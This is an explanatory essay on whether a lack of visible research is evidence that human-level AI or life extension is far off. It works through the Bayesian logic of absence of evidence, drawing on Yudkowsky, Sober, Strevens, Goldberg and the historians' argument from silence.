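# Does a Lack of Visible Research Show That Human-Level AI or Life Extension Is Far Off?

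## The argument and its three premises

Nobody knows when, or whether, AI will reach human level or medicine will add decades to human life. People who estimate the dates mostly use trends and expert surveys, but some also reason from the absence of visible research. They argue that if a machine as capable as a person were only a decade or two away, a large body of research leading up to it would already exist, and an interested outsider could find the papers, demonstrations and funding. An outsider who looks for such research and does not find it therefore has a reason to think the technology is further off. The same reasoning applies to life extension and to any other transformative technology, meaning one that would change human life as much as the industrial revolution did.

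The computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied a version of the argument to both technologies in *The Singularity Is Far*, a response to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted uploaded minds and eternal life around 2045. Aaronson's main reason for doubt was that stopping death and building a human-level AI both depend on much easier questions that nobody could yet answer. He pointed to missing answers rather than missing researchers, but he likewise reasoned from the absence of something that should come first. Baumann's *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) argued from a shortage of ground-breaking results in AI. Sceptics still ask about missing signs, as Naam does in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) about AI systems that improve AI systems.

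AI research was a small field when people first made this argument about it. In a 2016 study of AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser cited the AI scientist Stuart Russell's estimate that industry had probably invested more in the field in the previous five years than governments had since it began. AI research is now one of the most visible fields in the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks reports in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026) that every bus in San Francisco carries AI advertisements.

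### The premises

Let T be the number of years within which someone thinks the technology might arrive. The argument then runs:

1. **Lead time.** A technology that will arrive within T years needs substantial research under way now.
2. **Visibility.** Research on that scale would show.
3. **Search.** People have looked for it and have not found it.

So arrival within T years is less likely than it seemed before anyone looked.

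The lead-time premise contains two claims, one about duration and one about scale. On duration, Brooks allows ten to twenty years for a new research idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. The writer Kevin Kelly expects life extension to take a long time whatever AI can do, because immortality would require many generations of experiments on living organisms before anyone got to humans. The claim about scale is expressed by the word "substantial", and one person working alone for twenty years would refute it despite meeting the claim about duration.

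The premise that research would be visible rests on ordinary incentives. Scientists publish to get jobs, companies show prototypes to raise money, and half-finished versions of a technology are often useful themselves. A reader commenting on Brooks's blog contrasted this last point with a flight to the moon, where a traveller has nothing to show until the landing because the space in between is empty. The reader expected the path from present machines to human-level AI to produce many useful devices and "interesting fragments of minds".

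The search premise is about the person making the argument, while the other two are about the technology. A biologist who has read the journals on ageing for twenty years and a commuter who has seen no headlines can both say they know of no relevant research, but only the biologist has looked for it. The standard replies to the argument don't address this premise, which is a little odd, since it is often the weakest when people make the argument casually.

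If all three premises were certain, a failure to find research would prove that the technology is not near, because near arrival would guarantee a find. But each premise is only usually true, and the exceptions add up. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the technology will arrive within T years. There is a 90% chance that substantial research is under way, an 80% chance that such research is visible, and a 90% chance that a searcher finds what is visible. The searcher then succeeds in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of such cases and finds nothing in the other 35%. Failure to find research can therefore lower the probability of an early arrival, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero.

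### What a timeline is

A conclusion of this kind applies to a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date at which a technology arrives. In conversation people shorten it to a single year, which leaves out much of the information. The philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) with the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading proponent of early dates. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his probability ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own distribution, for AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that doubles the pace of science and technology, has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

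Missing research shifts probability in such a distribution from the near years to later ones, including "never". Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Suppose a thorough search found nothing, and this ruled out the current term but gave no information about which later date was more likely. Scaling up the other figures to total 100% gives 49%, 18% and 33%. The next term is now more likely than before, so evidence against an early date doesn't by itself justify concluding that the date will be very late.

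The conclusion also depends on a person's initial estimate. If one person starts at a 60% chance of arrival within ten years and another starts at 2%, both can accept the argument and lower their estimates but still disagree about what to do.

### What would arrive, and how soon

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do essentially any intellectual task a person can. Definitions differ, and the choice affects which signs should appear first. Muehlhauser suggested a machine that could match the median worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* uses a stricter test, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more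 cheaply than human workers. A machine that cost 5,000 times a clerk's salary could pass Muehlhauser's test but fail AI Impacts' test. It would also have almost no customers, so an observer who watched only the market would miss it.

The boundary of AGI has become harder to place as AI has improved. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which looks sharp from the valley but vague to hikers walking into it. He notes that an article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that AI had already reached AGI. He uses a stricter standard himself but grants that the matter is debatable.

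Life extension means medical treatment that slows or reverses ageing enough to add decades to a human life. Curing one disease of old age would not count, nor would the slow rise in average lifespan from better hygiene and wealth. The boldest version is "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine restores at least a year of a person's life expectancy for every year that passes. USC's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as telling an audience in 2024 that diligent people would reach it by 2029.

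The argument works well against a five-year target. A treatment that will add decades to patients' lives by the early 2030s has to exist in some form today, and doctors have to be testing it or preparing to. If nobody can find such trials, the forecast could come true only in very unusual circumstances. The argument is weaker against a forty-year target. The approach that succeeds in 2066 may not have a name yet, and if it takes ten to twenty years to get from idea to demonstration, as Brooks estimates, its first paper could appear in the 2040s. The lead-time premise is therefore nearly a truism when T is five but may be false when T is forty. Someone who says "There is no sign of it, so it won't happen in our lifetimes" is drawing a conclusion about the next half-century from evidence about the next decade or so.

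Forecasters currently defend both near and distant dates for AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. This is a narrower milestone than human-level AI. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) put AGI at 2050. Seeing no sign of a technology is a much stronger objection to a date one year away than to one twenty-four years away.

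### Four kinds of missing sign

"There's no sign of it" can mean at least four things. The speaker may see no inputs to research (money, people and computing power), no publications, no demonstration that the technology works even in a laboratory, or no product that people outside the laboratory can use.

| Sign | Human-level AI | Life extension |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Investments of billions of dollars in companies that aim at it | Large budgets and heavy hiring at institutes that study ageing |
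| Publications | Papers on how a machine could pick up a new job from a few examples | Papers on how to repair the damage that builds up in old cells |
| Demonstrations | One program that plays many games well after training on a single game | Treated mice that live far longer than untreated ones |
| Products | A service that an employer can hire in place of an office worker | A drug that doctors prescribe to slow ageing |

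Products appear only after the research is done, so their absence is to be expected unless they are very close. No pharmacy sells a drug that adds thirty years to life, but that would be equally true if such a drug were fifteen years away or a hundred and fifty, so it hardly helps to choose between the two. It does count heavily against a forecast that the drug will arrive next year. The argument from missing products is therefore weak on lead time, though it has little trouble with visibility or search, because buyers have to be able to find a product.

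Papers come early, often decades before a technology works. If a competent search finds no serious publication on any route to the technology, most of the lead time probably still lies ahead, so a lack of papers supports predictions much further into the future than a lack of products does. But papers are easier than products to withhold or overlook. A laboratory can stop publishing and keep working, and the important paper may be published but hard to pick out among thousands that lead nowhere.

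Demonstrations fall between these cases, and Brooks offers an unusually clear example. In 2018 he predicted that no robot in use before 2028 would be able to physically help old people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. In mid-2026 he declared himself right eighteen months early, because he knew of no robot that could do even one of those tasks repeatedly. His argument is hard to fault over eighteen months, because a machine that nobody can yet make work in a laboratory will not be in people's homes by then. He adds that the real date is "much, much further away", but the missing demonstration gives less support to that claim, since a field can go from no demonstration to a good one within a few years.

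Inputs are harder to interpret. Large spending is difficult to hide, but it can continue for decades on something that never works, and it can also start late. *AI fire alarm scenarios* imagined venture capitalists investing several billion dollars a couple of years before AGI. If large investments come that late, their absence would cast doubt on a two-year forecast but have almost no bearing on a ten-year one.

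### Three replies

People who reject the argument usually say one of three things. The first is that a few people can do the decisive work. This disputes the word "substantial" in the lead-time premise. Research still has to be under way, but it may involve only a dozen people and a modest budget, which nobody would notice in figures for spending or hiring. This objection weakens arguments from missing inputs more than arguments from missing papers, because a dozen people can still publish.

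Others appeal to secrecy, which challenges the premise that such research would be visible. On this view, the research exists and may be large and going well, but the people who run it have reasons to keep quiet. It is easier to withhold papers and demonstrations than to hide buildings, electricity bills and the movements of well-known scientists.

The third reply also attacks visibility, but it doesn't assume that anyone is hiding research. It holds that research can look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds, so outsiders may see the work without recognizing its progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this reply to Aaronson in a comment under *The Singularity Is Far*. He wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible both a century and five years before they were achieved. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a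 page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the more recent example of ChatGPT, which came out in 2022, although AI at its level had seemed decades away the year before.

Yudkowsky objected that Aaronson had mistaken his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. Yudkowsky thought nobody could predict well when AI would arrive, and he did not conclude that it was near either.

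## When not finding something is evidence that it is not there

Yudkowsky accepts that missing signs can carry information, though his reply to Aaronson can sound as if he denies it. In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), he argued that if seeing something would make a hypothesis more probable, then failing to see it must make the hypothesis less probable. This is a theorem of probability that people on both sides of the argument about timelines can accept. They mostly disagree about how much less probable the hypothesis becomes, which the theorem doesn't determine.

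### Why silence must count for something

Call a technology "near" if it will arrive within T years and "far" if it will arrive later or never. Someone is about to search for visible research on it. Either the search finds some or it ends in silence, which means that the person looked and found nothing. The person's present probability that the technology is near must then satisfy

P(near) = P(found) × P(near, given found) + P(silence) × P(near, given silence)

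because every way for the technology to be near falls under one outcome or the other. The present probability is therefore a weighted average of the two probabilities that the person might hold after the search. An average lies between the figures that go into it, so if finding research would raise the estimate, silence has to lower it. The only exceptions are people who are already certain about the technology or about how the search will end.

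The equation also limits how much finding nothing can lower the estimate of someone who expected to find nothing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the technology is near and is 95% sure that a search will find no research. Even if finding some would make them certain that the technology was near, finding none can't lower their estimate below about 16%. A person who says "Of course there are no papers, and that shows how far off it is" may be counting one belief twice, since their estimate already included the expected lack of papers.

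### A worked example

Suppose the person starts out believing there is a 20% chance that the technology is near. If it is near, there is an 80% chance that the search finds visible research. If it is far, the chance is still 30%, because scientists often work on technologies that are many decades away. These figures are invented, and they are easiest to follow as counts out of 1,000 imaginary cases.

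| | Near | Far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search finds research | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Search finds nothing | 40 | 560 | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

We find no research in 600 of the 1,000 cases. The technology is near in 40 of those, so finding nothing lowers the probability that it is near from 20% to about 6.7%. We find research in the other 400 cases, and the technology is near in 160 of them, so finding research raises the probability to 40%. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the two probabilities average to the original 20% (0.6 × 6.7% + 0.4 × 40% ≈ 20%).

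A quicker method uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Silence has a probability of 0.2 if the technology is near and 0.7 if it is far, so the ratio is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. A starting probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 2/7 gives odds of 1 to 14, which is about 7% again.

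In a 2009 paper on missing evidence, the philosopher Elliott Sober relied on a principle about this ratio called the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio measures how strongly. People with different starting points can therefore agree on the strength of the evidence. If they agree that silence has a ratio of 0.29, someone who began at 60% moves to 30%, and someone who began at 2% moves to 0.6%.

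The three replies to the argument all imply that this ratio is closer to 1 than sceptics think. Small teams, secrecy and unimpressive early results each make it more likely that we would see no research even if the technology were near. If the chance of seeing no research when the technology is near rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the ratio becomes 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Seeing no research then lowers the probability that the technology is near from 20% to only about 15%. If that chance reaches 0.7, seeing no research is equally likely whether or not the technology is near, so the probability stays at 20%.

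Yudkowsky's remark about flight and atomic energy describes that last situation. If a technology looks as distant shortly before it arrives as it did long before, people can't use how distant it looks to judge whether it is near. This is consistent with his theorem, which applies only to signs that would have been informative if they had appeared.

The chance of finding research when the technology is far off also matters. Physicians and alchemists looked for ways to prolong life centuries before anyone had a realistic chance of success, so research can be visible even when the technology is very far away. If the chance of finding research were 0.7 instead of 0.3 in the far case, and again 0.8 in the near case, finding none would lower the probability that the technology is near from 20% to about 14%, rather than to 7%.

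### Can silence count in favour?

Yudkowsky's main example comes from a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 the California politician Earl Warren told a congressional hearing about the danger of a "fifth column", a hidden group of enemy agents, among Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that there had been no sabotage, Warren answered that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that the saboteurs were waiting to strike together, as Japan had at Pearl Harbor. Yudkowsky objects that a fifth column might hold back, but sabotage is even less likely if there is no fifth column, so the lack of sabotage made a fifth column less probable.

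Some readers of the essay replied that Warren could have been reasoning consistently from a bad starting point. They considered three possibilities: no saboteurs, disorganized saboteurs who would already have acted, and a disciplined group that was waiting. Suppose these start at 50%, 30% and 20%, which is far too generous to Warren, and that the chances of a quiet few months under each possibility are 100%, 20% and 90%. After those months, the probabilities are 68%, 8% and 24%. The disciplined group has become slightly more likely, but the probability that there are any saboteurs at all has fallen from 50% to 32%.

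Finding nothing can therefore support the most secretive version of a hypothesis while counting against the hypothesis as a whole. The same reasoning applies to the claim that a laboratory is close to human-level AI and hiding it. A lack of visible research makes a secret project more probable relative to an open one. But it raises the overall probability that human-level AI is near only if research is more likely to go unseen when human-level AI is near than when it is far off.

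### Strong absence and weak presence

In the worked example, finding research doubled the probability and finding none cut it to a third. With other signs, the two effects can differ far more in size. Yarrow Bouchard gave chess as an example in a comment under *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (2025), an essay arguing that the effective altruism movement expects AGI much too soon. Bouchard wrote that if computers couldn't play chess competently, that would be strong evidence against imminent AGI, but that their being able to play it, as IBM's Deep Blue could in 1996, is not strong evidence that AGI is imminent.

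Competent chess is close to a prerequisite for AGI, but a machine can play it without being anywhere near AGI. If computers have a 99% chance of playing competent chess when AGI is near and a 60% chance when it is far, success at chess raises a 20% probability that AGI is near to 29%, while failure cuts it to 0.6%. Bouchard added that nothing close to AGI had appeared in the thirty years since Deep Blue. Others dispute that, but success at chess was weak evidence that AGI was near either way, since even an AGI built in 2025 would have come three decades later.

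Bouchard treated investment the same way. Judging by analysts' reports, Bouchard thought investors were paying for better office software and customer service, and that heavy spending on AI was therefore little evidence about AGI. Another commenter had made the related point that very useful AI could justify high share prices without being able to do all human work.

Some signs work the other way round and are informative only when they appear. The blog post *"Absence of Evidence is Not Evidence of Absence" As a Limit* (2023) uses a suspect's confession. Let p be the chance that a guilty suspect confesses, and suppose that the guilty are r times as likely to confess as the innocent. A confession then has a likelihood ratio of r in favour of guilt. The lack of one has a ratio of

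(1 − p) / (1 − p/r)

and as p shrinks with r held fixed, this approaches 1. With r at 20 and p at 0.5, a missing confession has a ratio of about 0.51, which roughly halves the odds of guilt. With p at 0.01 the ratio is 0.99. A confession would be just as damning as before, but hardly any guilty suspects confess, so the lack of one means almost nothing.

A leaked document from a secret laboratory would be a sign of this kind. The table compares it with the earlier examples, using invented figures that include a starting probability of 20% for each.

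| Sign | Chance of seeing it if near | Chance if far | Probability of "near" after seeing it | Probability after not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible research, seldom hidden | 80% | 30% | 40% | 7% |
| Visible research, often hidden | 50% | 30% | 29% | 15% |
| Competent chess by computers | 99% | 60% | 29% | 0.6% |
| Leaked document | 5% | 0.1% | 93% | 19% |

Sceptics therefore have the strongest case when they can point to the absence of something that must come before the technology. Human-level AI and life extension require research of some kind, but that research may not have to be *visible*. The dispute about secrecy and small teams is over whether it could go unnoticed.

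### Looking without finding

Sober's central example was the search for fossils. If two living species have a common ancestor, creatures intermediate in form between them probably once existed, and an expedition might dig for their remains. In *Objective Evidence and Absence* (2008), a comment on Sober, the philosopher Michael Strevens points out that we may lack a fossil because the expedition hasn't come home yet, or because its truck broke down on the way to the site. Sober and Strevens agree that the lack of a fossil could be evidence about ancestry only if the expedition completed its dig and found nothing.

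Christopher Stephens, in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (2011), considers bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Someone who stays in bed has roughly zero chance of seeing tracks, whether or not a bear came by. The likelihood ratio for seeing no tracks is therefore 1, and they have learned nothing about whether a bear was there.

A careless search provides weaker evidence than a proper one, but more than not searching. Suppose the person in the worked example searches so briefly that they would catch visible research only half as often. The chance of finding nothing is then 60% if the technology is near and 85% if it is far, so finding nothing lowers the probability that it is near from 20% to 15%, instead of to 7%. Halving the chance of catching visible research weakens the evidence about as much as raising the chance of secrecy from 0.2 to 0.5 did. Someone who has not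 searched at all can still reason that other people would have told them about the research, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well those people would have noticed and reported it.

Stephens also requires a reasoner to use everything they know. In his example, a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin. Smooth snow is then equally likely with or without a bear, so it is no longer evidence that there was no bear. Background knowledge can also strengthen a conclusion. Someone who looks for promising trials of an anti-ageing drug and finds three failed ones should reason from the failures as well as from the absence of promising trials.

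Stephens adds that even when his conditions hold, they show only that silence should lower the probability. They don't show by how much, or what to believe once other evidence comes in.

### The slogan and its defence

All this seems to refute the saying that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Its earliest known appearance in print was in 1895, when the geologist Thomas Sheppard attributed it to a colleague, Dugald Bell, in a discussion of how boulders had ended up far from the rock they broke off from. Two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence. Some geologists thought that the sea had once covered the land and that floating ice had dropped the boulders. Bell answered that a sea that high would have left traces all over the country, and that hardly any had been found. His argument is consistent with the saying if the saying is about cases where evidence would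 be scarce anyway.

Sober took the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to mean that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. Strevens found this awkward, because it makes the slogan a false statement that people use to mean something else. He looked for a reading on which the statisticians who print it on T-shirts could mean it literally.

He proposes that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence. He calls evidence objective to the degree that informed people agree on its likelihood ratio. If an expedition finds the intermediate fossil, everyone agrees that the creature existed, because the chance of finding its fossil if it had never lived is zero. If the expedition finds nothing, everyone agrees that this is evidence against the creature's existence, but not on how strong the evidence is. Its strength depends on where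 the animal lived, how often its bones fossilized and whether the team dug in the right place, and experts disagree about all three. They therefore can't tell whether the creature never existed or nobody has looked hard enough.

Strevens's account fits the dispute about timelines well. Most participants would grant that a lack of visible research is somewhat more likely if the technology is far off. They disagree about whether research that is close to succeeding stays hidden 20% or 50% of the time, and they have no agreed way to settle it.

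It is less clear that finding research would be more objective evidence than finding none. Research on life extension doesn't prove that life extension is near, whereas a fossil does prove that an animal existed. Strevens's answer for cases like this is that some disputed quantities cancel. Suppose research exists with a probability of 0.9 if the technology is near and 0.3 if it is far, and outsiders notice a share v of whatever exists. Finding research is then 0.9v/0.3v times as likely if the technology is near as if it is far, which is 3 for any v. For finding none, the ratio is (1 − 0.9v)/(1 − 0.3v), which is 0.26 if v is 0.9 but 0.80 if v is 0.3. People who disagree about v can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is if they find research, but not if they find none. But v cancels only if it is the same whether the technology is near or far, and people who appeal to secrecy say that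 it isn't, because researchers hide their work more carefully as they get close. If they are right, the strength of the evidence from finding research is open to dispute as well.

Strevens admits that his reading has an extreme consequence, which is that a fruitless search is never scientific evidence that a thing doesn't exist unless it covers every possible place. He was interpreting the slogan rather than defending it, and he allowed that the view may go "a little too far", which it does. Suppose someone puts a coin at random into one of a hundred boxes, or keeps it in a pocket, and a searcher opens ninety-nine boxes and finds nothing. Everybody can agree that this result had a 1% chance if the coin was in a box, and the one unopened box doesn't make it unscientific. People who can't agree on a figure can still agree on a limit. If all sides accept that near research stays hidden at most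 half the time, and keep the other figures of the worked example, they must also accept that silence lowers the 20% probability to 15% or less.

Research can also reduce disagreement about the ratio. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer argues that scientists are right to treat missing evidence as evidence even where they had little hope of finding any, because doing so leads them to examine the assumptions that connect the evidence to the hypothesis. His example is the debate about when the Earth's plates began to move. Many geologists think certain rocks form only where one plate slides under another. Those rocks are missing from the older record, either because the plates were not moving or because the rocks were later destroyed. The geologist Robert Stern argues that traces of plate movement survive from an earlier period and a later one, so any traces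 from the period in between should have survived too. If he is right, we would probably have found traces from that period had the plates been moving, so their absence is evidence that the plates were not. Brewer's argument gives a reason to investigate why evidence is missing, but it does not make the absence stronger evidence before anyone has investigated.

### When the missing thing is an argument

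People sometimes reason from missing arguments rather than missing research: "Nobody has given me a good reason to expect AGI within ten years, so I don't expect it." Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, worked out when this is sound. They treat the number of good arguments that exist for a hypothesis, discovered or not, as something a person can be uncertain about, and set four conditions:

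1. The person is not certain how many good arguments exist.
2. The more of them exist, the more probable the hypothesis is.
3. The more of them exist, the less likely the person is to have found none.
4. For someone who already knew the number, having found none would give no further information about the hypothesis.

Conditions 2 and 3 allow ties, as long as the hypothesis is more probable, and finding nothing is less probable, at one number than at another, and the person considers both numbers possible. Finding no good argument then lowers the probability of the hypothesis.

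Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that there are two good arguments for AGI within ten years and that there are none. They would give AGI within ten years a 50% chance if there were two and a 10% chance if there were none, so they start at 30%. They think that if the two arguments existed, they would have a 30% chance of missing both. When they look and find none, the probability that two exist falls from 50% to 23%, and the probability of AGI within ten years falls from 30% to 19%.

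Condition 4 is the most likely to fail for AI. If the best reason to expect AGI soon is an experimental result inside a company, and companies guard such results more closely when AGI is near, then whether an outsider hears a good argument depends on secrecy as well as on how many good arguments exist. Not hearing one is still some evidence against an early date, but it is weaker evidence than the calculation gives. With enough secrecy, it could be no evidence at all, or even evidence for an early date.

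Eva and Hartmann themselves raise a more general objection, which is that the same reasoning works against the opposite hypothesis. Someone who has found no good argument that AGI is *more* than ten years away has a reason to doubt that too, and it is selective to count the lack of arguments on only one side. Eva and Hartmann allow an exception where a person has no views about possible arguments on the other side. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson thought that claims of existence were like this. In his view, the case against green goblins is just the lack of any reason to believe in them.

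There can be independent arguments against AGI within ten years, such as Brooks's estimate of how long a new idea takes to reach a laboratory demonstration. On Hanson's view, there can't be such arguments against goblins. The exception for goblins, which puts the whole burden of argument on those who believe in them, therefore doesn't apply to early AGI. A sceptic who has found no good argument for an early date also has to consider how good the arguments for a late one are.

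## When "I would have heard about it" is a good reason

Most people who think that human-level AI or life extension is far off haven't searched for research on it. They rely on scientists, journalists and friends for news, and assume they would have heard about a breakthrough. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed this inference in a 2010 book and in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). He thinks it can give people knowledge, but only if their community meets certain conditions.

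In an Illinois Times article, Goldberg describes a friend who denied that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over the past two decades, reasoning that he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the news received little coverage. But by the same reasoning, anyone who hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower collapsed can be confident that it is still standing.

### Goldberg's conditions

Goldberg sets five conditions, which Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list by name:

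1. **Source existence.** The community contains some source that the person relies on for facts of this kind.
2. **Reliable coverage.** If such a fact were true, the source would find it out and report it.
3. **Sufficient interval.** Enough time has passed for the source to do so.
4. **Silence.** The person has come across no such report.
5. **Receptivity.** The person would have come across a report if there had been one.

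In Goldberg's view, a true belief that meets all five conditions is knowledge. People can usually tell whether they have heard a report, but find it much harder to tell whether the other four conditions hold. Goldberg's friend, for example, was wrong about reliable coverage.

Pedersen and Kallestrup combine source existence, reliable coverage and sufficient interval into one condition they call epistemic coverage. In a broader sense that includes receptivity, coverage is the degree to which a community would discover a given kind of fact and pass it on to the person reasoning.

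Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that a person with good enough coverage has evidence for a claim if and only if the claim is true, at least for most claims of the relevant kind. Suppose such a person has no evidence that a drug slows ageing. If the drug did slow ageing, the person would have evidence of it, so it doesn't. By the same rule, the person then has evidence that it doesn't. Lacking enough evidence to justify believing the claim therefore justifies believing its opposite. This conclusion is much stronger than Yudkowsky's theorem, under which missing evidence lowers a claim's probability by some unknown amount, and it requires much better sources.

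The words "only if" matter too, because silence is weaker evidence when there are false alarms or visible research on distant technologies. Newspapers announce cures for ageing fairly often, so readers learn less from a year without such news than they might think.

It is also hard to check how reliable a source is about something that has never happened. Anyone can look up a sports page's record of reporting transfers, but no newspaper has a record of reporting that life extension is ten years away. Pedersen and Kallestrup note that some philosophers judge reliability by a source's actual record, while others also count what it would do in similar possible cases. For a new technology, people mostly have to guess at those possible cases, and they disagree about them.

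### Arguments from silence in history

Historians face the same problem when a chronicle doesn't mention an event. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan 2012) sets out three requirements for arguing from such a silence that the event didn't happen, which John Lange gathered in 1966 from handbooks of historical method. There must be a surviving document that doesn't mention the event, its author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and the event must be one the author could not have overlooked. Lange thought that arguments from silence were only ever suggestive, and that experts had to judge each one separately.

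Lange's requirement of a complete list is stricter than anything in Goldberg's account. Newspapers don't list every building still standing, but their readers would learn if the Eiffel Tower collapsed. Few sources on research meet Lange's standard. A public register of clinical trials comes close, since its purpose is to record every trial, but journal editors choose what to print, and an experiment that nobody writes up may leave no public trace. Lange has no equivalent, though, of Goldberg's conditions of sufficient interval and receptivity. A historian reading a chronicle centuries later doesn't have to wonder whether the news has had time to arrive.

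Timothy McGrew proposed a probabilistic version in 2014, which Milstead explains in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. McGrew asks how likely the author was to notice the event, how likely the author was to record it after noticing it, and how likely the record was to survive and become known to historians. Multiplying the answers gives a minimum for the chance that we would have evidence if the event had happened:

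P(evidence, given event) ≥ P(noticed) × P(recorded, given noticed) × P(survived, given recorded)

If each of the three answers is 90%, their product is about 73%, and a lack of evidence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each answer is 67%, that probability stays below 60%, so three steps that each probably worked can still make a very weak argument.

An argument from silence is weaker when it depends on a longer chain of people noticing and reporting something. Milstead's main case is a Victorian argument that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the gospels of Luke and John, because the church historian Eusebius never mentions that he did. The argument depends on what Papias would have noticed and written, and on what Eusebius would have noticed and written about Papias, so it needs six probabilities. If all six are 95%, the argument is about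 as strong as McGrew's example with 90%. If all six are 60%, it raises a 50% probability that Papias did not know the gospels to about 51%. Someone who concludes that scientists have found nothing because no journalist has mentioned a finding relies on the same kind of chain.

Lange doubted that historians could find the probabilities, because an event may be the only one of its type. In reply, Milstead suggests trying the highest and lowest values a reasonable person would accept. This seems right for human-level AI too. If the conclusion changes completely within that range, nobody should rely on it much.

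### Three people who have heard nothing

Suppose a laboratory got a promising result two years ago on a route to human-level AI or a treatment for ageing. Other researchers on the same problem will probably hear of it first, through talks, drafts and conversation. A paper follows months or sometimes years later. Scientists in nearby fields may notice it if a colleague cites it or a general journal discusses it. Newspapers will probably ignore it unless a press office promotes it or it is easy to explain.

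In the table, a specialist, a scientist in a nearby field and a newspaper reader each start out thinking there is a 20% chance that such a result exists, and none of them has heard of one. The figures are invented, on the assumption that nobody spreads false reports.

| | Others learn of the result | They report it where the person looks | The person comes across the report | Chance of having heard | Probability after hearing nothing |
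|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% | 6% |
| Scientist in a nearby field | 90% | 50% | 60% | 27% | 15% |
| Newspaper reader | 90% | 10% | 30% | 3% | 20% |

All three can truthfully say "I haven't heard of anything." The specialist has a strong reason to doubt that the result exists, while the newspaper reader has almost no reason to. The scientist in a nearby field may be the most likely to go wrong, since a chemist, for example, can feel as confident as a specialist in ageing without having the same contacts. The specialist's advantage also depends on how open the laboratory is. If the chance that others learn of the result falls from 90% to 20%, not hearing about it lowers the specialist's probability that it exists only to 17%.

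In *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (2026), Levy argues that ordinary people can rely on news coverage for the broad outlines of science that matters to public policy, but not for fine details or obscure subjects. His example is a video claiming that the best estimate of how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles is 2.45 to 3.98 degrees rather than 2.5 to 4. A viewer can't reject this by saying "I would have heard", because no newspaper would report so small a change. By the same standard, readers can be sure that no pharmacy sells a pill that adds thirty years to life, but someone could have found the mechanism for such a pill without their hearing about it.

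Levy's argument also lets readers benefit from the specialists' better position by asking whether they would have heard if most experts had changed their minds. This works only if experts respond to good evidence and news of their change of view spreads, but it doesn't require a journalist to recognize an important experiment. A reader who hasn't heard of such a change among biologists of ageing has some reason to think they haven't seen a breakthrough. Many AI researchers publicly expect human-level AI soon, so the same reasoning doesn't support the view that it is far off.

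Even a specialist can miss recent progress because results take time to be published. If a result usually takes eighteen months to reach print, a specialist who relies on papers and has seen nothing by December 2026 knows only how things stood in the middle of 2025. That delay hardly matters in a slow field, but a lot can change in AI in eighteen months, so a person who wants to rule out recent progress there needs faster sources than journals.

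### Why a source keeps quiet

A source may have reasons not to report what it knows. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) used a Bayesian network (a set of linked variables with probabilities for how each depends on the others) to model how people should interpret such silence. Their variables include what the source wants people to believe, how much it prioritizes that over honesty, how bad the consequences of an inaccurate statement would be, and whether it knows the answer.

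In the model, a source tells the truth when the truth suits it. Otherwise, it lies if the penalty for lying is small and stays quiet if the penalty is large. So when the penalty is large and a well-informed source stays quiet, the true answer is probably the opposite of the one it would like to give. Silence is weaker evidence when the source may not know the answer.

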